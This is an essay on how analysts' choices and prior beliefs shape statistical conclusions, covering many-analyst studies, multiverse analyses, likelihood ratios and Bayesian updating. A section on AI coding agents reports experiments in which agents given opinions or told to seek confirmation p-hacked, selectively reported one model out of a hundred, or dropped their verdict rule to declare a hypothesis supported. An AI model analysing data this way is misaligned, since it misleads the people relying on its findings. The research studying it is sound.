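The geophysicists who used Babylonian eclipse records had to decide which tablets to trust and how to convert their times, and other geophysicists might have decided differently. Researchers can measure how much such decisions matter with a many-analyst study, in which independent researchers use the same dataset to answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. Models may have gone into producing the data, but everyone starts with the same data, so differences between their answers come from how they analysed it.

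### Twenty-nine answers about red cards

The design became well known in 2018, when Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published the answers of 29 teams to the question of whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they are, and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. A result is statistically significant if its p-value is below some limit, usually 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect.

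The teams estimated that a dark-skinned player's odds of getting a red card were between 0.89 and 2.93 times a light-skinned player's, with a median estimate of 1.31. The estimates differed partly because the teams, between them, adjusted for 21 different combinations of other variables. For example, if defenders get more red cards than strikers, a team that compares only players in the same position can get a different answer from a team that compares all players, and the data don't determine which comparison to make.

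The split of 20 to nine probably makes the teams look further apart than they were. Two teams could both estimate odds 1.3 times as high, but only one might report significant evidence because the other used a method with wider error bars.

### A hundred published claims

Organisers of many-analyst studies may pick questions they expect analysts to disagree on. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, randomly sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as economics, psychology and political science. They chose one claim from each study and sent the original data to at least five analysts, who each reported a single main result. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

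To compare results from different methods, Aczel and colleagues converted them where they could into Cohen's d, which measures the size of an effect in standard deviations:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Suppose students with a tutor score 73 on average, students without one score 70, and the standard deviation of the scores is 10. Then d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 0.3. Aczel and colleagues counted a reanalysis as giving the same result if its d was within 0.05 of the original, which in this example means a difference of 2.5 to 3.5 points. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses were that close. When they widened the limit to 0.20, 57 percent gave the same result.

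The 34 percent is less alarming than it sounds because the band is narrow. With 100 people in each group, the sampling error in d is about 0.14, so a reanalysis can fall outside the band and still be well within the original error bars. But the analysts all had the same sample, so sampling error can't explain why they differed. Their choices add uncertainty that the usual error bars leave out.

The analysts agreed more about conclusions. In 74 percent of the reanalyses they reached the same conclusion as the original study, in 24 percent they found no effect or could not tell, and in 2 percent they found the opposite effect. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original. If disagreement had been equally likely for every claim, we would expect all five analysts to agree with the original on only about 22 claims (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). So some claims hold up under reanalysis much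 better than others.

Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. In an experiment, researchers assign people to groups at random, so apart from the treatment, the groups differ only by chance and an analyst can simply compare them. With observational data, the analyst has to decide which other differences to adjust for, as with the footballers' positions.

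Aczel and colleagues found no sign that the dissenters were just bad at statistics. Analysts who rated their own expertise higher agreed with the original conclusion no more often, and neither did those whose work other experts rated more highly. Some of the dissenters and some of the original authors may still have made mistakes. The analysts had also read the original papers, which may have drawn them towards the published answer, although some may have wanted to find something new.

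The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with an average d of 0.49, compared with 0.73 in the original studies. Aczel and colleagues had chosen only claims with a significant result. If some of the original researchers had tried several analyses and published the one that gave the strongest result, other analysts of the same data would usually find smaller effects.

Economists have found something similar in their own field. *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a reanalysis of 17 non-experimental papers from a leading journal. On average, 51 percent of a paper's alternative tests gave a significant result, counting only tests that independent experts rated at least as valid as the original. The figure was 0 percent for one paper and 93 percent for another. Economists' predictions of these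 figures were too high, but they could tell which papers would hold up best.

### Does opinion explain the spread?

Silberzahn and colleagues asked the red-card analysts what they expected to find, and their expectations did little to explain their results. Bias is more likely on immigration, because many researchers have strong opinions about it. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used an earlier experiment in which 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Before the 158 researchers saw any data, the organisers asked them whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then estimated 1,253 statistical models.

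The organisers of that experiment, Breznau among them, had earlier concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in their results. Borjas and Breznau argued that the analysis behind this conclusion was flawed because it compared teams with different opinions while holding constant the kind of model they used. If opinion affects results by leading researchers to choose certain models, holding the models constant hides the effect. It is like studying whether smoking shortens lives by comparing only people with equally healthy lungs. This argument seems right, whatever the data show.

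Borjas and Breznau measured each result by how much support for social policies changed as immigration rose. The simple averages differed little, at 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. But adjusting for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines increased the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). According to Borjas and Breznau, five decisions about model design accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Other researchers in the experiment, who rated the models without knowing who had made them, gave lower scores to both the pro- and anti-immigration teams than to the moderate teams.

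The estimated effect of ideology depended almost entirely on the adjustment for discipline. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but objected to how the teams had been grouped, which they called a coding error. Adjusting for discipline means comparing teams only with others in the same category. Four teams were alone in their categories, so their 80 data points had no influence on the result. These teams' results happened to go against the hypothesis of bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl regrouped the teams so that these four counted, the effect was no longer significant.

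*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, reports that Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 models in all. The effect was significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close relatives of it. Auspurg and Brüderl also argued that when an effect is absent from the simple averages and appears only after an adjustment, researchers need to explain why the adjustment should reveal it. In their view, Borjas and Breznau had not explained this. (The two did suggest that researchers' training might affect both their politics and their methods.)

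In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error "simply false". They said they had already acknowledged their small sample and saw no reason to correct their conclusions. In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman noted that their paper marked results as significant at p < 0.10, which is common in economics, but that a table in the reply used p < 0.20, which he had never seen before.

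Whether the grouping was an error or a choice matters little, because an effect that disappears once four of the 71 teams are counted is weak evidence that opinion biases research. But the data can't show that opinion has no effect either, because few of the teams opposed immigration. It is also unclear which result a biased researcher would want. For example, a commenter on the blog post mentioned libertarians who favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes.

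### Analysts with assigned beliefs

The effect of a researcher's opinions is hard to isolate because they come with a particular training and career, and nobody can randomly assign a sociologist a new opinion about immigration. Experimenters can do something like this with AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that write and run their own analysis code. The assigned opinion is a few sentences in the agent's instructions, which may not work the way a person's belief does. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how much opinions can change the conclusions drawn from a dataset than of how they affect human researchers' conclusions.

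Bertran and colleagues had agents run almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. They described the hypothesis to some agents as plausible and to others as implausible. They told a third group to look for analyses that supported it, and encouraged a fourth to do something close to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference to how often agents found support for it. That rate differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between agents given the sceptical description and those given the strongest encouragement.

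A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis and rejected those with serious faults. It rejected 21 to 23 percent of the analyses by agents described as neutral, sceptical or favourable, and more than half of those by agents seeking confirmation. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a similar result with the immigration data. They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each. When given an anti-immigration opinion, the agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates and final verdicts stayed about the same. When the agents were told to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, although its estimates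 hardly moved. To get from estimates to a verdict, an analyst needs a rule, for example that four out of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under the new instructions, Claude Code left out its rule rather than loosening it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a much larger effect of opinion alone. They asked AI agents how immigration affects support for welfare programmes, and gave half of them the opinion that immigration laws should be much tougher and half the opinion that they should be much more relaxed. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted a hundred models, ten at a time, looking at the results after each batch, and then chose one to report. On average, the agents that favoured immigration reported effects 0.020 more positive than the other agents did. The same thing happened with questions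 about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real connection with people's attitudes. The two groups' results still differed by 0.008, so their reports are weak evidence about immigration, much like the flashes that Pettersson's assistants reported in Vienna.

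According to the agents' records, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round and moved apart as they chose which models to try next. In one example, two agents saw much the same small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to other differences between countries and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. This is Duhem's problem again, since the second agent kept its hypothesis by blaming an auxiliary assumption. It may well have been right to do so, because countries do differ in many ways besides immigration. The gap between the groups widened again at the end, when the agents picked one model out of a hundred.

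Most of the reports passed review. A different AI system judged that 86 percent of them had no major errors, and 31 of a sample of 40 passed with at least two of three human reviewers who had doctoral-level training. The pass rates were about the same for agents with opposite opinions. But the reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen model, roughly what a reader of a published paper sees, and not the 99 models that the agent left out.

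Miao and colleagues also report that the gap between their agents was 72 percent of the gap between human researchers. That figure deserves little weight, partly because the human results come from Borjas and Breznau's data, and the main finding of that study is in dispute. Miao and colleagues also sorted the agents by their opinion about immigration laws, but the human teams by how strongly they had believed that immigration reduces support for social policies. Someone can welcome immigration and still believe that it reduces this support. The gap between the agents is still a sound result.

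Miao and colleagues' agents may have responded more strongly than the others because their instructions did more than state an opinion. The instructions described a scientist who approaches data analysis from that perspective and trusts their own judgement about which findings are credible, and every round began with the reminder "Recall your perspective on this research question." The agents also had to try a hundred models and keep one, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues let their agents decide how many models to fit and looked at all the results. Opinion probably matters most when analysts can see the results, keep searching and report only one of them, as many human researchers do.

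### Would enough data remove the need for theory?

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, wrote that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". On this view, people need theories only because they have too little data, and machine learning can find the patterns without a theory.

One problem is that a larger sample reduces only one kind of uncertainty. An estimate depends on which people happened to be in the sample and on which analysis the researcher chose, so its total variance has two parts:

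total variance = average sampling variance + variance between analyses

If sampling and the choice of analysis each contribute a standard deviation of 0.10, the total is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. A sample a hundred times larger cuts the sampling part to 0.01, but the total falls only to about 0.10 because the variation from the choice of analysis stays the same. Aczel and colleagues found that analysts' results differed from the original results about as often with large datasets as with small ones.

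The immigration data include answers from 152,594 people but cover only about 107 combinations of country and year. The level of immigration is the same for everybody in a country in a given year, so interviewing more people in the same countries and years would not add any new levels to compare.

More data also can't settle what a question means. The most important choice in Miao and colleagues' experiment was how to measure immigration. Agents that used the share of residents born abroad mostly found that immigration reduces support for welfare, while those that used the rate of new arrivals tended to find the opposite. "Immigration" can mean either, so researchers have to decide which one matters, and that requires some theory of why immigration would change people's attitudes.

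Machine learning lets people predict with less theory, because they can test a program's forecasts on cases it has never seen without knowing how it makes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a view on which a trained model is like an oracle that gives predictions without reasons, so we can trust it only on outside grounds, such as its track record. But anyone who relies on a track record assumes that new cases will resemble the old ones, which is a belief about the world. Researchers also can't test their answers to the immigration question this way, because no dataset contains the true effect of immigration.

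Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the oracle view. They argue that a network that does well on new cases has learned some of the world's structure from its training data, and that researchers can extract explanations from it. If they are right, successful machine learning is closer to acquiring a theory than to doing without one.

AI analysts also bring prior knowledge to a dataset. In Bertran and colleagues' early tests, some agents answered the red-card question by recalling the published findings instead of analysing the data.

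### Reporting every reasonable analysis

If a single analysis is one choice among many, researchers can report the others too. They can also preregister, publishing their plan before they see the results, which stops them from choosing the analysis that gives the answer they want. But as Aczel and colleagues point out, choosing a plan in advance doesn't make it better than other reasonable plans, which might have given a different answer.

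In a multiverse analysis, one team analyzes the data using every combination of choices it considers reasonable. With six ways of measuring support for welfare, two of measuring immigration and three of handling differences between countries, there are 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 analyses, and a few more choices bring the number into the thousands. The team reports the range of results. This takes much less work than recruiting dozens of teams, but it covers only the options that one team thought of.

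Miao and colleagues used AI agents to generate some 6,000 analyses of the immigration question for about $100, and 4,392 of them passed their review. The estimated effect was negative in 71 percent of these. The middle 95 percent of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, to describe where one reported result falls in such a collection:

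m = 2 × (share of analyses with a result at least as low, or share with a result at least as high, whichever is smaller)

A p-value measures how often other samples, analyzed the same way, would give a result this extreme if there were no effect. An m-value measures how often other analyses of the same data would give a result this extreme. One human team found a strongly negative effect, 12.2 standard errors below zero. Its m-value was 0.03, which means that only about 1.5 percent of the agents' analyses gave a result that low. The p-value for such a result is practically zero, but it doesn't show how unusual the analysis was.

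If human researchers chose their analyses in the same way as the agents, 5 percent of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5 percent. Among significant results, it was 40 percent for the human researchers and 17 percent for the agents. Miao and colleagues think this points to substantial selective reporting. Another explanation is that people and AI agents analyse data differently. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. The human teams also reported about 21 models each, which we would not expect if they were hiding all but their favourite.

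A low m-value doesn't show that a result is wrong. If nearly everyone ignores an important difference between countries, the one researcher who allows for it will get an unusual answer and a low m-value, and may be the only one who is right. Any count of analyses has the same limitation. Auspurg and Brüderl found no effect in 81 of their 84 models, which is good evidence that the effect is fragile, but many of those models share the same assumptions, so they are not 81 independent pieces of evidence against it.

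The m-value also depends on the choices of whoever assembled the collection of analyses. Miao and colleagues used equal numbers of agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions, and a different mixture would have given different m-values. Because most of the agents' results were negative, the middle 95 percent ran from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it. A team that reported an effect 3 standard errors above zero would therefore get an m-value under 0.05, while a team that reported one 5 standard errors below zero would not. This difference in treatment is fair only if the agents' analyses lean negative for good reasons.

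Miao and colleagues checked whether the choice of AI system mattered by rebuilding the collection with another company's agent. The two versions agreed on whether a human result was extreme for 93 percent of the results. But both agents followed the same instructions, so this doesn't test the effect of the mixture of opinions or the list of choices that the agents had to vary.

Experts also disagree about which analyses are good enough to include. Miao and colleagues measured how often pairs of human reviewers agreed on whether an analysis had a major error. Agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI reviewer matched the majority of the human reviewers on 28 of 40 analyses and was more lenient than they were. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) leaves the decision to a single AI auditor that rates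 each option once, and acknowledges that another run might have produced different ratings.

Making the analysts agree does not in itself solve the problem. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents repeated a many-analyst study from finance, then reviewed one another's work to produce the best paper. Their results still differed after the review. Where the agents did converge, they seem to have copied the examples they saw, and that kind of agreement adds no evidence.

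Researchers can narrow the spread by specifying the analysis more precisely. In both Bertran's and Miao's experiments, agents told only which quantity to estimate still disagreed. But when Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one of the original red-card teams, and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. Whoever writes a method in that much detail, though, has already made most of the decisions that divided the analysts.

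Aczel and colleagues suggest using new data to learn from the disagreement. Suppose one method finds an effect in a dataset and another doesn't. If the first method finds the effect in every new sample and the second never does, the two are probably measuring different things, and a theory of the phenomenon should explain why. If the method that finds the effect changes from one sample to the next, the disagreement is more likely to be noise.

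## Can the strength of evidence be stated apart from anyone's prior opinion?

Two analysts who use the same method on the same data and get the same result can still reach different conclusions if one of them doubted the claim beforehand and the other did not. They could avoid this by publishing only the likelihood ratio, which multiplies prior odds in Bayes' rule, and letting each reader supply a prior.

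### Reporting the ratio

A result like the first strep test's has a probability of 0.95 if a claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 19, and the result raises a reader's credence from 0.5 to 0.95. A reader with a credence of 0.01 has prior odds of 1/99, which become 19/99, a probability of 0.16. The second reader still thinks the claim is probably false, but both agree that the evidence multiplied their odds by 19.

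The British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Weight of Evidence* that any sensible measure of the strength of evidence must meet two requirements. The strength should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. A person's final probability for the claim should depend only on that strength and their initial probability. Good deduced that the strength must increase with the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false, and depend on nothing else.

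How much the evidence raises a probability depends on the prior, so it isn't a measure of the evidence's strength apart from anyone's prior opinion. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.75, but no finite ratio can raise it by the same amount again, from 0.75 to 1.

Good preferred the logarithm of the ratio, which he called the weight of evidence, because weights add where ratios multiply. He had learned to use it from Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where they broke German codes during the Second World War. Turing measured it in "bans", after the town of Banbury, where a printer made the sheets they worked on. A tenth of a ban is a deciban:

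weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 19 is 12.8 decibans. One deciban is a ratio of about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest change in the strength of evidence that a person can notice.

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. Each six is twice as probable with the loaded die, which adds 3 decibans for "loaded". Any other number is 4/5 as probable, which subtracts 1 deciban. Anyone can keep this score, whatever they thought of the die at the start. A score of 20 decibans means the rolls are 100 times as probable with the loaded die as with the fair one. In Good's example with that score, a fair die would produce so many sixes only about once in 1,670 repeats of the experiment. So a reader who took the p-value of 1/1,670 to mean odds of 1,670 to 1 against a fair die would overstate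 the evidence nearly seventeenfold.

Turing also noticed that the ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1. With a fair die, a throw gives a ratio of 2 one time in six and 4/5 five times in six, and 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Because the average is 1 and a ratio can't be negative, a planned experiment will produce a ratio of 20 or more in favour of a false hypothesis at most one time in twenty. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's prior, which is a good reason to report ratios.

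Good defined the two probabilities relative to background information, which he called G, and then left G out of the formulas to keep them short. But G contains the auxiliary hypotheses, so both probabilities depend on them.

### An instrument that may be broken

Suppose that the instrument behind the ratio of 19 may be broken, and that a broken one gives a positive result half the time whatever the truth. A reader who thinks it is 50 percent likely to be working has to average over the two possibilities:

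probability of a positive result if the claim is true = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725

probability of a positive result if the claim is false = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275

The ratio is 0.725 / 0.275, or 2.6. The evidence takes this reader from 0.5 to 0.725 instead of 0.95.

| Credence that the instrument works | Likelihood ratio of a positive result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 17.3 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 |
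| 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 1 |

The figure of 2.6 is far below 10, the midpoint between 19 and 1, because nearly all the false positives come from broken instruments. A working instrument rarely gives a positive result when the claim is false.

Small doubts about the data matter more when the likelihood ratio is large. In 1919 the 4-inch telescope at Sobral measured a deflection of 1.98″, with a standard deviation of about 0.18″. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75″ and the Newtonian theory 0.87″. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else went wrong, the likelihood ratio in favour of Einstein is about 80 million. Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a 1% chance that a hidden fault spoiled the plates, and that such a fault could have put the result anywhere between 0″ and 3″ with equal probability. Her ratio is about 290, because nearly all of the 80 million depended on being certain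 that there was no such fault.

An analyst can partly repair the report by publishing the probability of the result for each combination of the claim being true or false and the instrument working or broken. Readers can then combine these with their own probability that the instrument works. Publishing only a likelihood ratio for each state of the instrument would not be enough, because the reader's overall ratio also depends on how often a broken instrument gives positive results. If it did so only 1 percent of the time, its ratio would still be 1, but the reader's overall ratio would be 16 instead of 2.6. Even with all the probabilities published, the repair is only partial because it covers only faults that somebody has thought of.

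A reader's opinion of the claim can also affect the strength of later evidence. Suppose two readers both give the instrument a 0.5 chance of working, but one has a credence of 0.5 in the claim and the other 0.01. After a positive result, the first reader's credence that the instrument works stays at 0.5. The second thinks the result was probably false, and her credence that the instrument works falls to 0.11. If they then use the same instrument to test an unrelated claim, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2.6 for the first reader and 1.2 for the second.

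So people can separate the strength of evidence from their opinions about the claim, but only if they agree about the auxiliary assumptions. Sumpter goes further. He argues that Bayes' theorem only relates parts of a belief system to one another, since a person fixes the probability of each possible result before seeing any data, and that real learning happens when people discard the whole system and build another. He is right that 0.95 and 0.05 are beliefs, but people with opposite views of a claim can share those beliefs and check them by trying the instrument on cases where they already know the answer.

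### Vague claims

In Good's example, a loaded die lands on six exactly a third of the time. Most claims are less exact, and Good calls a plain likelihood ratio between two exact hypotheses "a very special case".

Suppose the claim is only that the die favours six, and it lands on six 10 times in 30 throws. The likelihood ratio against a fair die depends on how heavily the die is loaded:

| Chance of a six if the die is loaded | Likelihood ratio against a fair die |
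|---|---|
| 1/3 | 11.8 |
| 1/2 | 2.2 |
| 2/3 | 0.012 |

These throws are good evidence of cheating to a gambler who thinks cheats load dice lightly, but strong evidence of a fair die to one who thinks cheats always load dice to land on six two times out of three. A gambler who is unsure has to average the ratios, weighting each by how likely they think that version is. Giving equal weight to a 1/3 and a 2/3 chance of a six produces a ratio of 5.9. Those weights are a prior over the versions of the claim, so the analyst can't report a single number and leave the priors to the reader.

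The analyst can instead publish the table, or a curve showing the ratio for every possible loading. That is practical for a die, but the claim that immigration reduces support for welfare has versions that differ in the size of the effect, the meaning of "immigration" and the countries covered, and nobody has a complete list of them.

The other side of the ratio has the same problem even when the claim is exact. "The patient does not have strep" covers dozens of other causes of a sore throat, and the 5 percent false-positive rate is an average over the causes that the study's patients had.

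### What does a glance contribute?

Both readers in these examples are certain what the result was. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher of probability, thought that experience often leaves people unsure even of that. Sumpter quotes him as saying that the senses are not "telegraph lines" that deliver sentences for people to accept as evidence.

Take Sellars's tie salesman again. He knows that a certain tie is green or blue and gives each a credence of 0.5. In his stock, 80 percent of the green ties and 30 percent of the blue ones are silk, so his credence that this one is silk is 0.55. He glances at it under the shop's new electric light. It looks green, and his credence in "green" rises to 0.8. Jeffrey's rule gives the effect on his other credences:

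new P(H) = P(H given E) × new P(E) + P(H given not E) × new P(not E)

Here E is "the tie is green" and H is "the tie is silk", so his new credence in silk is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.70. The rule assumes that the glance does not change his conditional credences, so he still thinks 80 percent of green ties are silk. If the glance had made him certain of the color, the rule would reduce to ordinary Bayesian updating.

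Jeffrey's rule takes the 0.8 as given, but that number depends on the salesman's prior credence as well as on the glance. Suppose a colleague had found the tie in a box marked "blue" and began with a credence of 0.2 in green. After the same glance, he should be less confident than the salesman. In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field tried to isolate the part that comes from experience alone. In effect, he represented the glance as a factor that multiplies the odds on E. The salesman's odds went from 1 to 4, so the factor is 4. The colleague's odds go from 1/4 to 1, which gives him a credence of 0.5. A glance would then have a strength of its own, as the positive test does with its ratio of 19.

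Field's version also makes the order of experiences irrelevant, since the factors give the same product in any order. If we use final credences in Jeffrey's rule, order matters. A salesman whose first glance sets his credence at 0.8 and whose second sets it at 0.6 ends at 0.6, but he would end at 0.8 if the glances came in the opposite order.

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg apply the same requirement to learning from other people. If you are 40 percent confident of something and read a columnist who is 80 percent confident, the rule they favour multiplies your odds by hers, which gives about 73 percent. Averaging would give 60. The rule treats her 80 percent as evidence with a ratio of 4, which is right if she started at 50 percent and evidence moved her to 80. If she started at 80 percent and learned nothing, you have updated on her prior. You could have avoided this if she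 had published the ratio for her evidence.

Daniel Garber soon found a problem with Field's proposal. If the same glance always multiplies the odds by 4, the salesman can look at the tie three times under the same lamp and reach odds of 64 to 1, a credence of 0.98, without learning anything new.

Jonathan Weisberg raised a more basic objection in 2009. Holists, following Duhem and Quine, think that what an experience supports depends on background beliefs, so learning something new about the background can undermine that support. Suppose the salesman has a credence of 0.25 that the new lamp makes blue ties look green. Before he glances at the tie, he regards its colour and the state of the lamp as unrelated. The glance raises his credence that the tie is green from 0.5 to 0.8. Then an electrician tells him that the lamp does make blue ties look green. Since the tie would have looked green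 whether it was blue or green, his credence should go back to 0.5.

Jeffrey's rule, applied to "green" and "blue", keeps him at 0.8. The rule never changes conditional credences, so his credence about the lamp stays at 0.25 conditional on either colour. So after the glance he still treats the colour and the lamp as unrelated, and news about the lamp can't affect his opinion about the colour. Field's version has the same fault, because it doesn't change those conditional credences either.

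Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities. The salesman's conditional credences about the lamp should change when he sees a tie that looks green, so the rule's own assumption fails. We can repair the example by listing the tie and the lamp together:

| Possibility | Before the glance | After the glance |
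|---|---|---|
| Green tie, normal lamp | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| Green tie, distorting lamp | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Blue tie, normal lamp | 0.375 | 0 |
| Blue tie, distorting lamp | 0.125 | 0.2 |

The glance rules out a blue tie under a normal lamp, and the other three credences grow in proportion. His credence in "green" is 0.8, as before, but his credence that the lamp distorts has risen from 0.25 to 0.4. When the electrician confirms that the lamp distorts, only the second and fourth rows remain, and his credence in "green" returns to 0.5.

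Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a problem. Gallow thinks Weisberg is right, because neither ordinary updating nor Jeffrey's rule tells people how to respond to evidence that depends on a theory, and he proposes a new rule that does. Wagner's reply seems good enough to save Jeffrey's rule, but it doesn't save Field's project. In the table, the factor by which the glance multiplies the odds on "green" is 1 divided by the salesman's credence that the lamp distorts. His credence is 0.25, so his factor is 4, but someone with a credence of 0.05 would get a factor of 20 from the same glance. The number that was meant to measure experience alone therefore depends on a prior belief about the lamp.

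### Does enough shared evidence bring people together?

People who begin with different opinions might not need to separate them from the evidence if the evidence eventually outweighed them. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind about two people who watch the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule. If the two agree at the start about which events are possible, then with probability 1 the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums it up: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

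Suppose one person expects a coin to land heads 80 percent of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen eight heads in ten tosses, and another expects 20 percent just as firmly. After ten tosses with five heads, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 65 percent and the second at 35 percent. After a thousand tosses with 500 heads, they put it at 50.3 and 49.7 percent.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved similar results for hypotheses stated in a formal language. They call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives zero probability to claims that could be true. Zero odds stay zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio, so someone who is certain from the start that the coin is fair will still give the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads after a thousand heads. If two people give zero probability to the same claims,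 their probabilities will, under certain general conditions, almost surely converge as evidence grows.

Gaifman and Snir also found that any prior someone can define mathematically is somewhat dogmatic, because it rules something out. A less dogmatic prior can always be defined, but it has to be more complex.

The theorems don't show how long agreement takes, and the "probability 1" of reaching it is calculated from the observers' own beliefs. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, if one person allows for everything the other thinks possible but not the reverse, merging is guaranteed to have probability 1 only under the second person's probabilities. The theorems also require both people to describe the observations in the same terms, and Feyerabend and Kuhn doubted that scientists with rival theories could do this.

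A more serious problem is that Blackwell and Dubins proved only that predictions merge, and people can agree on every prediction while disagreeing about what explains it. Suppose two experimenters measure the melting point of lead with the same sensor. One is convinced the sensor is accurate, and the other is convinced it reads 0.4 °C too low. After a thousand readings they will predict the next one equally well, but their estimates of the melting point will still differ by 0.4 °C. Gaifman and Snir's result about hypotheses doesn't help, because it applies only when the evidence can distinguish the rival hypotheses, and for that the experimenters would need a different kind of thermometer.

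Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, found something similar when they simulated the dispute over burning. Eight simulated chemists observed how much gas a burning substance took up, and eight observed how its mass changed. The chemists told one another what each theory predicted, but the gas observers still came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. Both groups favoured oxygen only when they also shared how strongly they supported each theory. This isn't a counterexample to the theorems, because the two groups saw different evidence, but real scientists rarely all see the same evidence.

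In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart weakened Blackwell and Dubins's assumption about which events are possible. The weaker assumption implies only that each person is certain the two of them will either reach consensus or polarize.

### How the same evidence can drive people apart

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Afterwards both groups held their original views more strongly. Ross and a colleague later wrote that this contrasted with "any normative strategy imaginable" for learning from evidence.

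*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that the same evidence can rationally lead two people to opposite conclusions. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks that Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the stronger player. Bob agrees with her about the board and about chess but thinks that Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

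The same evidence moves two people's beliefs further apart when its likelihood ratio is above 1 for the one who already thinks the claim more probable and below 1 for the other. This can't happen if the probability of the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true and they agree on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. It can happen when the probability of the evidence also depends on a third factor.

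Jern and colleagues describe two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has disease 1 or disease 2. A test shows high cholesterol, which favors one disease or the other depending on the patient's blood sugar. Suppose the probability of high cholesterol is 0.9 if the patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar, and 0.1 otherwise. Both doctors accept these probabilities, but nobody has measured the patient's blood sugar.

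| | Dr A | Dr B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that blood sugar is low | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prior for disease 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood ratio of high cholesterol | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Posterior for disease 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Neither doctor has reasoned incorrectly. They would agree about the strength of the evidence if somebody measured the patient's blood sugar, just as readers of the faulty instrument would agree if somebody tested it.

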